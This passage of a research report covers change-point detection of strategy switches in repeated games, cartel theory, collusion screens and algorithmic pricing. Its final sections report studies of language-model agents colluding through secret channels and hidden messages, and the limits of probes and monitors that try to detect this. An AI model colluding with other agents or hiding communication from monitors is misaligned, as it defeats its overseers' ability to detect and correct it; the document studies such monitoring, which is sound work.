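To count false alarms, an experimenter needs a period in which nothing changes, and there may be no such period if the agents are learning. The speaker and the listener kept adjusting their policies throughout training, so some of the alarms before episode 20,000 may have marked real changes in how they played. The false-alarm count would then be too high if the detector is meant to detect any change in behaviour, but still correct if it is meant to detect only changes in the task.

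One false alarm can also lead to more, because the opponent reacts when the learner changes its play. If a learner has been defecting against Tit-for-Tat and begins to cooperate after a false alarm, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 for one round and then rises to 3. A detector that monitors rewards could easily raise another alarm. If the learner then changes its play again, the opponent's reaction can trigger a third.

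In the soccer test by Yang and colleagues, ordinary policy reuse won about half as often when the opponent also used policy reuse as when the opponent switched among fixed policies. But win rates don't show how much of the drop came from slow recognition and how much from the opponent anticipating the reply.

Theory gives some idea of which reactive opponents a learner can cope with. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary regret ignores the learner's influence on the opponent. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and score 0.2 each, while two Tit-for-Tat players would cooperate and score 0.6 each. Liu and colleagues therefore define a new measure, repeated policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what the best alternative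 strategy would have achieved, given how the opponents would have reacted to it.

No learner can keep this regret low against every opponent. Low here means that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the opponents must have imperfect recall, so that they can't respond in completely different ways to every possible history. Otherwise an early mistake could affect the rest of the game. To make this precise, they assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially. Take two histories that differ only before the last L rounds. The probabilities of any action a after the first history and after the second must then satisfy

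1 − γ^(L+1) ≤ π(a | first history) / π(a | second history) ≤ 1 / (1 − γ^(L+1))

where γ is a constant from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.5 and the last 10 rounds identical, the two probabilities can differ by only about 0.05% (own arithmetic).

A short memory alone doesn't guarantee that low regret is possible. A partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever needs to remember only the last round, because its rule can be to cooperate only if both players have just cooperated. After the learner defects once, the partner defects in the next round, and each of its own defections then leads to another. Liu and colleagues point out that players can pass on information about distant events through their actions in this way, so low regret may be impossible even if everyone remembers only one round.

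The fading-memory condition is quite restrictive. Tit-for-Tat breaks it, since its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1 depending on the learner's last move. For one of their algorithms, Liu and colleagues require γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. If this limit also applies to the opponent, its cooperation rate can vary by no more than about 7 percentage points, whatever the learner does (own arithmetic). Another of their algorithms makes the milder assumption that the opponent has a bounded memory and gives every action some minimum probability in every situation. A Tit-for-Tat player that makes a mistake in 5% of rounds would meet this assumption.

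But that second algorithm needs opponents that change their strategies slowly. Liu and colleagues measure this by taking the largest change in any action probability between each round and the next, and adding these changes up over the whole game. The total must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. A switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully adds 1 to the total, because the probability of cooperating after a cooperative move falls from 1 to 0. The condition therefore allows sudden switches if they become rarer as the game goes on, but it rules out an opponent that keeps switching every 100 rounds.

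The guarantee also needs a very long game. To bring average regret down to ε, the number of rounds must be of the order of the total change divided by ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, that means roughly 10,000 rounds for each complete switch, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors (own arithmetic). The opponents in the first table switched far more often. Liu and colleagues' only experiment used the stag hunt, where two players who both minimised a simplified version of the new regret tended to reach a more rewarding outcome. The experiment had no switching opponent and no detector, so it doesn't show how long a detector would take.

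### Switches while a new model is being learned

BPR+, DriftER and Bayes-ToMoP all assume that the opponent keeps the same strategy while they learn a response to it. Yang and colleagues warn that learning may not converge otherwise. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* adds that frequent switches would make the opponent's strategy look random.

The published tests mostly respect this assumption. When BPR+ first faced the Bully strategy, it took about 60 rounds to detect it and learn a reply, while the opponent kept each strategy for 100 rounds. If the opponent instead switches at random with a probability of 0.01 per round, the chance of 60 rounds without a switch is only 55%, and with a probability of 0.02 it is 30% (own arithmetic). The tests of R-max# used the same switching probabilities, so these values are not extreme.

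If the opponent switches during learning, the learner can end up with a model that mixes two strategies and matches neither. Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat for half of the learning phase and Bully for the other half. The model will then predict that the opponent responds to cooperation with cooperation half the time. Under that model, steady cooperation earns 1.5 points a round and steady defection earns 1, so the learner cooperates. It will actually earn 3 points a round against Tit-for-Tat and 0 against Bully (own arithmetic). DriftER can discard such a model at the next alarm. BPR+ adds it to its library and may later choose it over a correct model.

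A few experiments have tested faster switching, but none isolates a switch during learning. In the random-switching games described earlier, MDP-CL earned 79% of the omniscient player's reward when the switching probability was 0.01 and 73% when it was 0.02 (percentages calculated for this report). In the Apple-Pear game, detection accuracy fell when the partner changed policy quickly. Neither result shows whether the learner noticed the switches too late, learned from mixed data or had too little time to use what it had learned.

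### What would a sound test report?

A sound test would include matched games with and without a strategy switch, and report the false-alarm rate alongside detection delays. It would also compare the detector's alarms with random alarms raised at the same rate. The experimenters would choose the detector's settings on one set of games and report results from another.

The test also needs a deadline, because some alarm will nearly always come if the game lasts long enough. *DARLING* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning in changing environments, uses one in its proof. A detection succeeds only if the alarm comes after the change and within a set number of episodes. The raw-return detector's alarm, 18,424 episodes after the reward change, would almost certainly be too late. The proof also requires every earlier detection to have succeeded, which is harder to achieve when an opponent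 switches often. If each detection has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60% (own arithmetic).

In tests, opponents should switch at random times, sometimes while the learner is still building a model. Some should drift at different speeds, some should learn, and some should use strategies outside the library. Reporting results separately for each pair of old and new strategies would help, because an average over obvious and hidden switches depends mainly on how often each kind occurs. Reports should also compare the agent's rewards with those of an omniscient player and an agent without a detector. Ravula and colleagues' short-window detectors made the team slower than it was without a detector, which detection accuracy alone wouldn't have shown.

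Finally, the test needs enough games. If a detector finds the change in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to 90%. Similarly, a detector that raises no false alarms in 10,000 rounds may still average one every 3,300 rounds (own arithmetic).

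## When does a detected switch mean that cooperation is breaking down?

An alarm from a change-point test doesn't show whether the players now cooperate less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the size of the gap between two batches of data but not its direction, so it can raise the same alarm when a partner stops cooperating as when a partner resumes cooperation after a long conflict. DriftER responds to any run of wrong predictions. A harmless change of convention can trigger both detectors. For example, if a speaker and a listener adopt a new code for colours, their messages change completely, but they cooperate as well as before.

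A designer can build CUSUM to detect falls in cooperation specifically, but a fall can have several causes. To judge whether cooperation is breaking down, the learner must also measure cooperation before and after the alarm. It then has to work out which player changed first, and whether that player adopted a new strategy or retaliated under its old one. In the prisoner's dilemma, measuring cooperation is easier than finding the cause of a fall, because the learner can count cooperative moves or add up both players' payoffs, which total 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both do.

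### One accidental defection

Suppose two Tit-for-Tat players, A and B, have cooperated for a long time. In round 6, A means to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 6 | Defects (accident) | Cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 |
| 8 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 9 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 |

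The players keep alternating until another accident interrupts them. Each now defects in half of all rounds instead of none and averages 2 points a round instead of 3. The CUSUM test from the earlier example was designed to detect a fall in cooperation from 0.95 to 0.60, with a threshold of 6.91. It would raise an alarm about A in round 12 and about B in round 13 (own arithmetic), even though both players still follow Tit-for-Tat.

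Counting defections separately for each situation, as described earlier, avoids this error. B defects in 50% of rounds overall, but in 0% of rounds after A has cooperated and 100% of rounds after A has defected, as Tit-for-Tat requires. A conditional CUSUM could compare Tit-for-Tat with Bully, allowing each a 5% error rate. Defecting in response to cooperation would add ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to a player's sum, and cooperating in response to cooperation would subtract 2.94. Defecting in response to defection would add nothing, because both strategies defect there. A's accidental defection raises its sum to 2.94, and its next move returns the sum to zero. B's sum stays at zero. To trigger an alarm, a player's responses to cooperation would have to include at least three more defections than cooperations over some stretch of play, such as three against none or four against one (own arithmetic).

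Several strategies look alike during a long stretch of mutual cooperation, so that stretch doesn't show how B normally responds to defection. If the learner has no earlier record of B retaliating and no strategy library that includes Tit-for-Tat, B's defections are behaviour in a new situation and only weak evidence for or against a switch.

The conditional record also helps show which player changed first. The learner can look for the earliest move that a player's own previous rule doesn't explain, which here is A's defection in round 6. Comparing the times of two ordinary alarms is less reliable, since each alarm has its own random delay. If B had defected by accident a few rounds earlier, B's sum might have started higher and reached the threshold before A's. Even the correct order doesn't establish intent, because a single unexplained defection may be an accident, and only repetition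 makes a new strategy likely.

Nobody switched in this example, but cooperation has suffered, so the learner has a reason to act. If B cooperates in round 7 instead of retaliating, both players immediately return to steady cooperation, and B earns 6 points over rounds 7 and 8 instead of 4. If B wrongly concludes that A has become Bully and defects from then on, A will copy it and both will earn 1 a round (own arithmetic), so B's mistake would cause cooperation to break down.

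Rare accidents have a larger effect if they keep happening. The next accident turns the alternation into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, with equal probability. In the long run, two Tit-for-Tat players spend about a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection (own arithmetic). During mutual defection, even the conditional test cannot distinguish them from two Bullies.

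### Inferring strategies from recent play

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, classified language-model agents by coding each move together with the outcome of the previous round, which could be mutual cooperation, mutual defection or exploitation by either player. They trained several classifiers on simulated games played with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov. When the simulated players made random errors in 5% of moves, a recurrent neural network identified the strategy in about 94% of cases, more than the simpler classifiers did.

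This classifier showed clear differences between language models from 2024 in games they played against each other. Llama 3.1 405B matched Pavlov most often, at 46.5%. Always defect accounted for 19.7% of Mistral Large's classifications and 10.2% of GPT-4o's. These shares cover only classifications with more than 90% confidence, and a record that fitted several strategies counted toward each of them. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, fit three of the four strategies. The shares therefore depend partly on how severely the other player tested each model.

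The 94% accuracy applies to simulated players that followed one of the four strategies, which other agents may not do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which learning algorithms sustained cooperation partly through win-shift, lose-shift, a cycling rule that humans hardly ever use. Huynh and colleagues' classifier has no label for this rule. It also assigns one strategy to a whole ten-round game, so it wasn't designed to find switches. A learner could compare the labels of successive games, but even at 94% accuracy, the labels would differ about 12% of the time when the strategy hadn't changed, assuming independent errors (own calculation).

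Players with different strategies can also cooperate equally often. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, Tit-for-Tat cooperates in half of all rounds, and so does a player that ignores its partner and tosses a coin. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a milder version of this when they repeated a large human experiment with language models, which played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. In the best-matching of nine models, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the humans. On a regular grid with four neighbours each, the agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average and the humans in 37%. But the agents responded differently to their neighbours' previous moves, and they varied less from each other, with a standard deviation of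 0.07 compared with 0.17 for the humans.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) provides a direct example of an agent mistaking retaliation for a strategy. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. Before every move, the model saw the payoffs and the last ten rounds, then reasoned in text. Das and Dube stopped the reasoning after each sentence, asked the model which opponent it faced, and recorded the probability of each answer.

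Against Tit-for-Tat, the model's final answer about its opponent's strategy was wrong in almost half of the rounds. As mutual defections filled the record, it increasingly mistook Tit-for-Tat for a player that always defects. Its own probability of defecting rose above 0.5, and its defections added to the misleading evidence. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Das and Dube point out that a wrong answer doesn't always come from faulty reasoning, because different opponents can produce the same ten-round record. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the model would need a longer memory or a cooperative test move to tell Tit-for-Tat from a player that always defects.

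The same bias did no harm against an opponent that played at random, because defection is the best reply to random play. The model identified this opponent only 26% of the time but still gave defection an average probability of 0.87. Misidentifying an opponent matters most when the right response is to cooperate.

### Measuring cooperation in larger games

In games where players move around a map and gather resources, no single move counts as cooperation, so a designer first has to decide which patterns of behaviour do. *SocialJax* (2025) compares the average rewards of cooperators and defectors for different numbers of cooperating co-players. A game counts as a social dilemma only if, among other conditions, players earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

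*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* turns such patterns into a continuous measure. The researchers first train a cooperative policy π_c and a defecting policy π_d for each agent by changing how much weight training gives to each agent's reward. They then mix the two:

π_w(a | s) = w · π_c(a | s) + (1 − w) · π_d(a | s)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the degree of cooperation. If the cooperative policy attacks with probability 0.1 in some state and the defecting one with probability 0.7, a policy with w = 0.5 attacks with probability 0.4 (own arithmetic). The scale only ranks policies, so one with a degree of 0.6 is more cooperative than one with 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

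The learner can't see w, so a recurrent neural network estimates it from a sequence of game images. The researchers trained this network only on fully cooperative and fully defecting play. A second part of the network learned to reconstruct the images, which improved the features used for classification. For policies between the two extremes, the network's output rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation. This relationship depended on the learner's own behaviour, so the researchers fitted a separate line for each of the learner's policies. Like the conditional test for Tit-for-Tat, this correction accounts for what the opponent was responding to.

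The tests used two games. In the Apple-Pear game, one agent gets 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other has the opposite preference. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01. A cooperator takes only its preferred fruit, while a defector takes both whenever the reward exceeds the penalty for moving. If each agent takes its preferred fruit, they earn 2 points together, compared with 1.5 if one agent takes everything (my calculation, ignoring movement penalties). In the Fruit Gathering game, both agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent for 20 frames. A defector fires often and a cooperator rarely.

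During play, the learner updates its estimate c of the opponent's degree after each new reading d:

cₜ = (1 − α) · cₜ₋₁ + α · dₜ

It then plays a policy slightly more cooperative than c. This small concession limits the loss against a defector and gives a willing partner something to reciprocate. When two such learners started by defecting, they reached full cooperation in both games. They took longer in Fruit Gathering, where the main sign of defection is frequent use of the beam.

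In the switching tests, the opponent alternated between full cooperation and full defection without warning. It switched every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The learner earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two agents together earned more than if the learner had always defected.

The paper gives no figures for the fall in accuracy under fast switching, but the settings explain part of it. In Fruit Gathering, α was 0.02, so the estimate takes about 34 steps to move halfway to a new value and 114 steps to move 90% of the way. If the opponent switches every 100 steps, 13% of the old estimate remains at the next switch. The network's input also includes the last 50 states, so it mixes old and new behaviour for half of each 100-step stretch. I calculated these timings and percentages from the settings.

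The estimated degree of cooperation shows whether an agent has become more or less cooperative, which a change alarm does not. It doesn't show why the agent changed, because an agent that fires in retaliation looks much like one that fires to get more apples. Lerer and Peysakhovich's 2018 method, which *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes as a generalisation of Tit-for-Tat, switches between learned cooperative and defecting behaviours in response to how the other agent behaves. If two such agents misread each other, they could end up in the same kind of feud as two Tit-for-Tat players.

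### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Tit-for-Tat retaliates against a move it has seen. If players see each other's actions only through noise, they may start punishing when nobody has defected. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse this with a model of a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high by limiting their output. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, which falls when a firm secretly produces more, but also when demand is weak.

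The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for T − 1 periods and then resume their collusion. Let g be a firm's expected profit per period during collusion, n its profit during competition, β the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger. The expected value of the arrangement to the firm is

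V = n / (1 − β) + (g − n) / (1 − β + (β − βᵀ) · F)

The second term is the gain from collusion, which shrinks as punishments become longer or more frequent. A firm that secretly produces more raises both its own g and F. In equilibrium, these effects balance at the agreed output, so no firm cheats, but price wars still happen because demand is sometimes low.

Every firm knows that the others haven't cheated, but the firms still have to punish low prices. If they ignored them, cheating would carry no risk and each firm would produce more. In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, F is 0.025 and T is 11. A price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in one (own arithmetic). These values are close to those that Porter estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s.

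The prisoner's dilemma can work in the same way. Suppose two players see only a shared signal and don't learn their payoffs until the end of the game. The signal is bad in 5% of rounds when both cooperate and in 50% when one defects. A player who defects gains 1 point and raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points. If the punishment is one round of mutual defection, the expected loss from defecting is 0.86 points, too little to deter a patient player. If it lasts two rounds, the expected loss is about 1.6 points, which is enough. The players then cooperate for an average of 20 rounds between punishments and earn about 2.8 points a round, and every punishment is a response to noise (own arithmetic).

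In Green and Porter's model, therefore, price wars sustain a cartel, whereas economists had often taken them as a sign that it was falling apart. A learner that knows such an arrangement exists can learn more from how long a conflict lasts than from its start. In the price example, an eleventh week of competition would be better evidence of breakdown than the first. Conflicts that occur much more often than F predicts would also suggest breakdown. If both players start defecting in the same round, that would be consistent with a shared signal, whereas Tit-for-Tat retaliates one round after the other player defects.

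A conditional test that remembers only the last round isn't enough here, because players respond to mutual defection with defection early in a punishment and with cooperation at its end. The test also has to track how long the punishment has lasted. The learner should still respond to some alarms that are probably false, because its response makes defection unprofitable. Punishing for a short, fixed period and then returning to cooperation keeps defection unprofitable. Green and Porter acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive, and learning agents may never settle into such an equilibrium. Without evidence of one, a learner shouldn't assume that a conflict will end by itself.

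### Judging a partner over a block of rounds

A player can reduce the number of mistaken punishments by waiting for more evidence. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studies an employer who sees whether a worker succeeds or fails in each period but not how hard the worker tries. The employer pays a constant wage for R periods and then reviews the total. If a worker who makes the agreed effort succeeds with probability a, the quota is

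q = R · a − B

where B is a margin for bad luck. A worker who meets the quota starts a new review period. One who misses it enters a penalty phase of M periods, in which both sides act only in their short-term interest, and then gets a new review. Radner compares the method to a statistical quality control chart, the kind of tool from which change-point tests developed. If B grows faster than √R but more slowly than R, the chance that an honest worker fails approaches zero as reviews get longer.

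The next table applies this to a partner that must meet a 90% cooperation quota and cooperates in 95% of rounds, defecting only by accident. It also shows what happens if the partner's cooperation rate falls to 80% (own arithmetic).

| Length of review | Quota | Partner at 95% fails | Partner at 80% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 18 | 7.5% | 79% |
| 100 rounds | 90 | 1.1% | 99.4% |

The longer review makes fewer errors of both kinds but gives a defector more time. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a learner that keeps cooperating with a Bully loses 1 point a round, while one that defects against Tit-for-Tat by mistake loses about 2. If the partner must be one of these two and many rounds remain, the learner should keep cooperating unless the probability of Bully exceeds two thirds (own arithmetic). So an alarm can justify starting a review before it justifies giving up on the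 partner. The fixed penalty also limits the loss when the learner misjudges its partner. The learner would lose about 40 points by defecting unnecessarily for 20 rounds, but 200 by defecting for the remaining 100 rounds of a game (own arithmetic).

Reviewing a partner against a quota can itself cause switches in behaviour. A worker who has already met the quota can stop trying until the next review begins, and one who can no longer meet it has no reason to try. If each review covers a block of 100 rounds and the quota is 90, a partner that cooperates in the first 90 rounds can defect in the last 10 and still pass. A detector running during the review would register a switch, although the partner might do the same in every block. Comparing whole blocks, or the same part of successive blocks, avoids this false alarm. Radner suggests rewarding successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty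 for larger shortfalls, so that the worker always has some reason to keep trying.

The best length for a review increases with how much the players value the future. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* explains that an efficient review collects signals over a number of periods proportional to 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of a reward next period relative to one now. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 would make the review ten times as long (own arithmetic). Even so, reviews may not be much better than judging each round as it comes. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare arrangements such as reviews, which rely on privately observed signals, with arrangements that adjust to public signals as they arrive. If the signals meet a condition for telling the players' deviations apart, the losses from imperfect monitoring shrink with the same power of 1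 − δ in both cases as players become more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore describe the gains from reviews as "small".

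## Can an outside observer use switch detectors as a warning signal?

An outside observer watches the agents but does not play. It could be a marketplace operator, a competition authority or a program that reads the agents' logs. A learner can respond to an alarm by changing its own play, but an observer's alarm helps only if someone acts on it.

### What can the observer see and do?

In some ways the observer is better placed than a player, because it can record every agent's moves and messages, including those of agents that never meet. But it earns no reward in the game, cannot make a test move and may not know what the agents want. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a harder case, in which several organisations run agents on shared infrastructure. The monitor sees messages, tool calls and their timing, often for only some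 of the agents, and has no access to the other organisations' models or private prompts.

The table shows which of the earlier methods such an observer could use.

| Method | What the player relies on | For an observer |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM and window tests on moves | The opponent's moves | Works unchanged |
| OPS-DeMo, Ravula and colleagues' network | The partner's moves and a list of known policies | Works if the observer has the list |
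| Patterns of Past Rewards | The team's rewards | Needs logged rewards or a substitute, such as the group's total output |
| MDP-CL, DriftER | A model learned by exploring | Needs a model built from recorded play |
| BPR+, Bayes-ToMoP | The rewards of its own responses | Fails as designed |
| R-max# and other drift exploration | Its own test moves | Fails |

An observer can replace BPR+ with a simpler calculation. It applies Bayes' rule to the probability of each agent's moves under each known strategy, so it needs no rewards. Unlike DriftER's model, a model built from recorded play covers only the situations that the agents happen to create.

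Shadowing is also harder to overcome without test moves. The observer may still find a hidden switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat if the agent has several partners, because the agent will start to cooperate with any partner that cooperates. The observer should therefore track each agent across all its partners as well as within each pair. If an agent adapts without an alarm of its own, the observer has to rely on the agent's moves unless it can read the agent's internal states.

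### Whose cooperation is it?

A player can tell from its own payoff whether a change hurts it, but an observer has to decide whose cooperation to measure. The firms in a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense, so an authority would want that cooperation to break down. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate problems. Conflict would usually appear as a fall in cooperation, and collusion as a rise within a small group.

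In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), competing language-model agents could accept a secret channel, and those that did used it to promise not to challenge each other in the game. Their challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307. If each decision to challenge were independent and the change sudden, a CUSUM test designed for this change would need only about four decisions to raise an alarm, with an average of 1,000 decisions between false alarms (own arithmetic). But the observer would also have to know that fewer challenges between the two allies, which could look like reduced conflict, were part of a pact against the other players.

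### False alarms across many agents

Suppose an observer runs a separate detector on each of 100 agents, and each detector averages 1,000 rounds between false alarms. Together they raise a false alarm about every 10 rounds. If the observer monitors every pair of agents instead, it needs 4,950 detectors and gets about five false alarms a round. In a game, these alarms will often come in bursts, because one agent's accidental defection can provoke others to retaliate.

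The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. To average 1,000 rounds between false alarms for the whole group, each of the 100 detectors must average 100,000. By the first-order formula for CUSUM, this increases the detection delay from about 12 rounds to 21 when an agent's cooperation rate falls from 0.95 to 0.60, and from 335 rounds to 556 when it falls only to 0.90 (own arithmetic).

However, a longer average time between false alarms doesn't make the first alarm more trustworthy. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, note that if no agent ever changes, the first alarm is false whether it comes after 10 rounds or 10,000. An observer that stops to report it therefore has a false discovery rate (the expected share of detections that are false) of 100%. They show that every detector with a finite mean time between false alarms has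 this problem in the worst case. Stricter rules exist, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that their thresholds can rise over time, so a late change may take very long to detect.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that they call error over patience. It divides the error by the expected monitoring time and takes the worst case over all change points and all rules for stopping:

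EOP = max (error when monitoring stops / expected monitoring time)

An observer that expects to watch for 100 rounds and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.1/100, or 0.001. This also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 rounds before the first alarm if nothing changes. One procedure requires less evidence from each agent when several appear to have switched at once. With 100 agents and a limit of 0.001, flagging a single agent requires a likelihood ratio of 100,000, while flagging ten at once requires only 10,000 for each. For the larger fall in cooperation, this shortens the detection delay from about 21 rounds to 17 (own arithmetic).

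The observer can also pool the evidence from all agents into one sum to test only whether anything has changed. If all 100 agents' cooperation rates fall from 0.95 to 0.90 at once, the pooled test needs about 3 rounds, whereas a detector for a single agent needs 335. But if only one agent changes, the test misses it because the other 99 agents' evidence keeps lowering the sum (own arithmetic). A pooled alarm also doesn't identify which agent changed, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that finding this out can require more evidence than raising the alarm.

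### Most alarms are false when breakdowns are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of breakdowns and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods, and one period in 1,000 holds a breakdown. In 100,000 periods, it catches 90 of the 100 breakdowns and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If breakdowns were ten times as common, the share would be 48% (own arithmetic). A detector that is useful in one market can therefore be nearly useless in another where breakdowns are rarer.

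The next table compares two remedies, a stricter threshold and a second check. We assume that the stricter threshold cuts false alarms to a tenth and lowers the catch rate to 80%, and that the second check confirms 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. All the figures are our own calculations.

| | Breakdowns caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
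| Original detector | 90 | 999 | 8% | – |
| Stricter threshold | 80 | 100 | 44% | About 4 more rounds for a fall to 0.60, 111 for a fall to 0.90 |
| Second check | 81 | 50 | 62% | The length of the check |

The second check works this well only if it fails in different cases from the first. When two Tit-for-Tat players keep retaliating against each other, the second check would need to test how each responds to cooperation instead of counting defections again.

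### What cartel screens have achieved

Competition authorities have been outside observers for decades. They see prices and bids but cannot take part in the market and rarely know the firms' costs. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) describes two relevant kinds of screen. A structural-break screen flags a sudden price change that supply and demand don't explain. A variance screen flags prices or bids that vary unusually little, since cartels tend to keep prices steady.

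The best-documented success comes from the Swiss competition commission, which describes its method in a note in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022). It chose two markers from past cartels. Rigged bids varied less overall, and the gap between the two lowest bids grew while the losing bids moved closer together. The commission applied these markers to construction tenders in the canton of St. Gallen and found that the suspicious tenders involved the same firms or the same area. Those firms' bidding patterns suggested that they took turns winning, and the commission found no innocent explanation in the local market.

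The commission opened an investigation in 2013 and sanctioned the firms in 2016. Every firm the screen had identified was guilty. The screen missed two cartel members, one with no bids in the data and another with too few. The two checks that followed the first flag contributed a lot to this success. The case also doesn't test change detection, because the screen compared tenders with thresholds from earlier cases rather than detecting when the cartel began.

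*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) studies a real change point, the collapse of a cartel that sold frozen perch to a US military purchasing centre. The average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation of prices rose by 263%. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but by much less.

An authority would rather detect a cartel when it forms, but formation is harder to detect than collapse. Suppose the weekly prices were independent and normally distributed around a known average. With 1,000 weeks between false alarms, a CUSUM test of the variance alone would need one or two weeks to detect the collapse, but about eight to detect the opposite change (own arithmetic). A calm week is weak evidence of a cartel because competitive markets have calm weeks too. Real prices may also change more gradually. The perch market took about ten weeks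 to move from one pattern to the other.

The same researchers then looked for clusters of steady prices among more than 260 gasoline stations in Louisville and found none. They acknowledge that the stations may have been competing or the screen may have missed a cartel. A structural-break screen applied to historical pasta prices flagged the known cartels in Italy and Spain and nothing in France, which had no cartel. But filters associated with the authorities missed most of the episodes in seven Brazilian fuel cartels.

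Screens for collusion have long produced false positives. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission monitored gasoline prices for unusual rises, but the rises it found were either brief or had obvious explanations, such as a broken pipeline or a refinery outage. The price changes were real but weren't signs of collusion. An observer can rule out some of these causes by comparing the suspects with similar firms elsewhere, since an outage affects every firm the refinery supplies. In the 1970s, a US Justice Department unit investigated identical bids for six years without finding a single conspiracy. Korea's automated screen gave so many high scores that officials struggled to choose cases. According to the OECD's background note, they had improved the screen by 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases they used it to sanction from 2007 to 2021 came in or after that year.

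### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Pricing programs can reach high prices without any agreement between their owners. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price.

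A switch detector could miss the collusion, which develops gradually during training and may have no change point. The programs keep prices high by answering a price cut with a price war, as in Green and Porter's cartel, and a detector could mistake that price war for a breakdown of the collusion.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used structural-break tests in a real market, German retail gasoline. They did not know which stations had adopted pricing software, or when, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. In markets with two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted. The break tests dated changes in how stations set prices, but the researchers needed a separate comparison of margins to link those changes to weaker competition.

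### Monitoring groups of language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents mostly look for collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, 2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to score each agent, then combines the scores for the group. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a task with hidden messages. AUROC is the chance that a random colluding case scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes were trained on agents instructed to collude, and transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions.

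Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, come closest to testing a switch detector. In their main test, three to eight agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. In some episodes, a hidden subgroup receives a secret instruction in round 1, 2 or 3 to push the option that the evidence doesn't support. Until then, these agents receive the same input as honest agents, so each of these episodes has a known change point.

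The live alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and a median delay of zero rounds. At one attempt per 1,000 episodes, about 10% of alarms would be real (own arithmetic). But the alarm mainly detected that the instruction to collude had arrived. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Their best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the probe's model processed. It also flagged 59% of the episodes in which the agents had the instruction and never acted on it.

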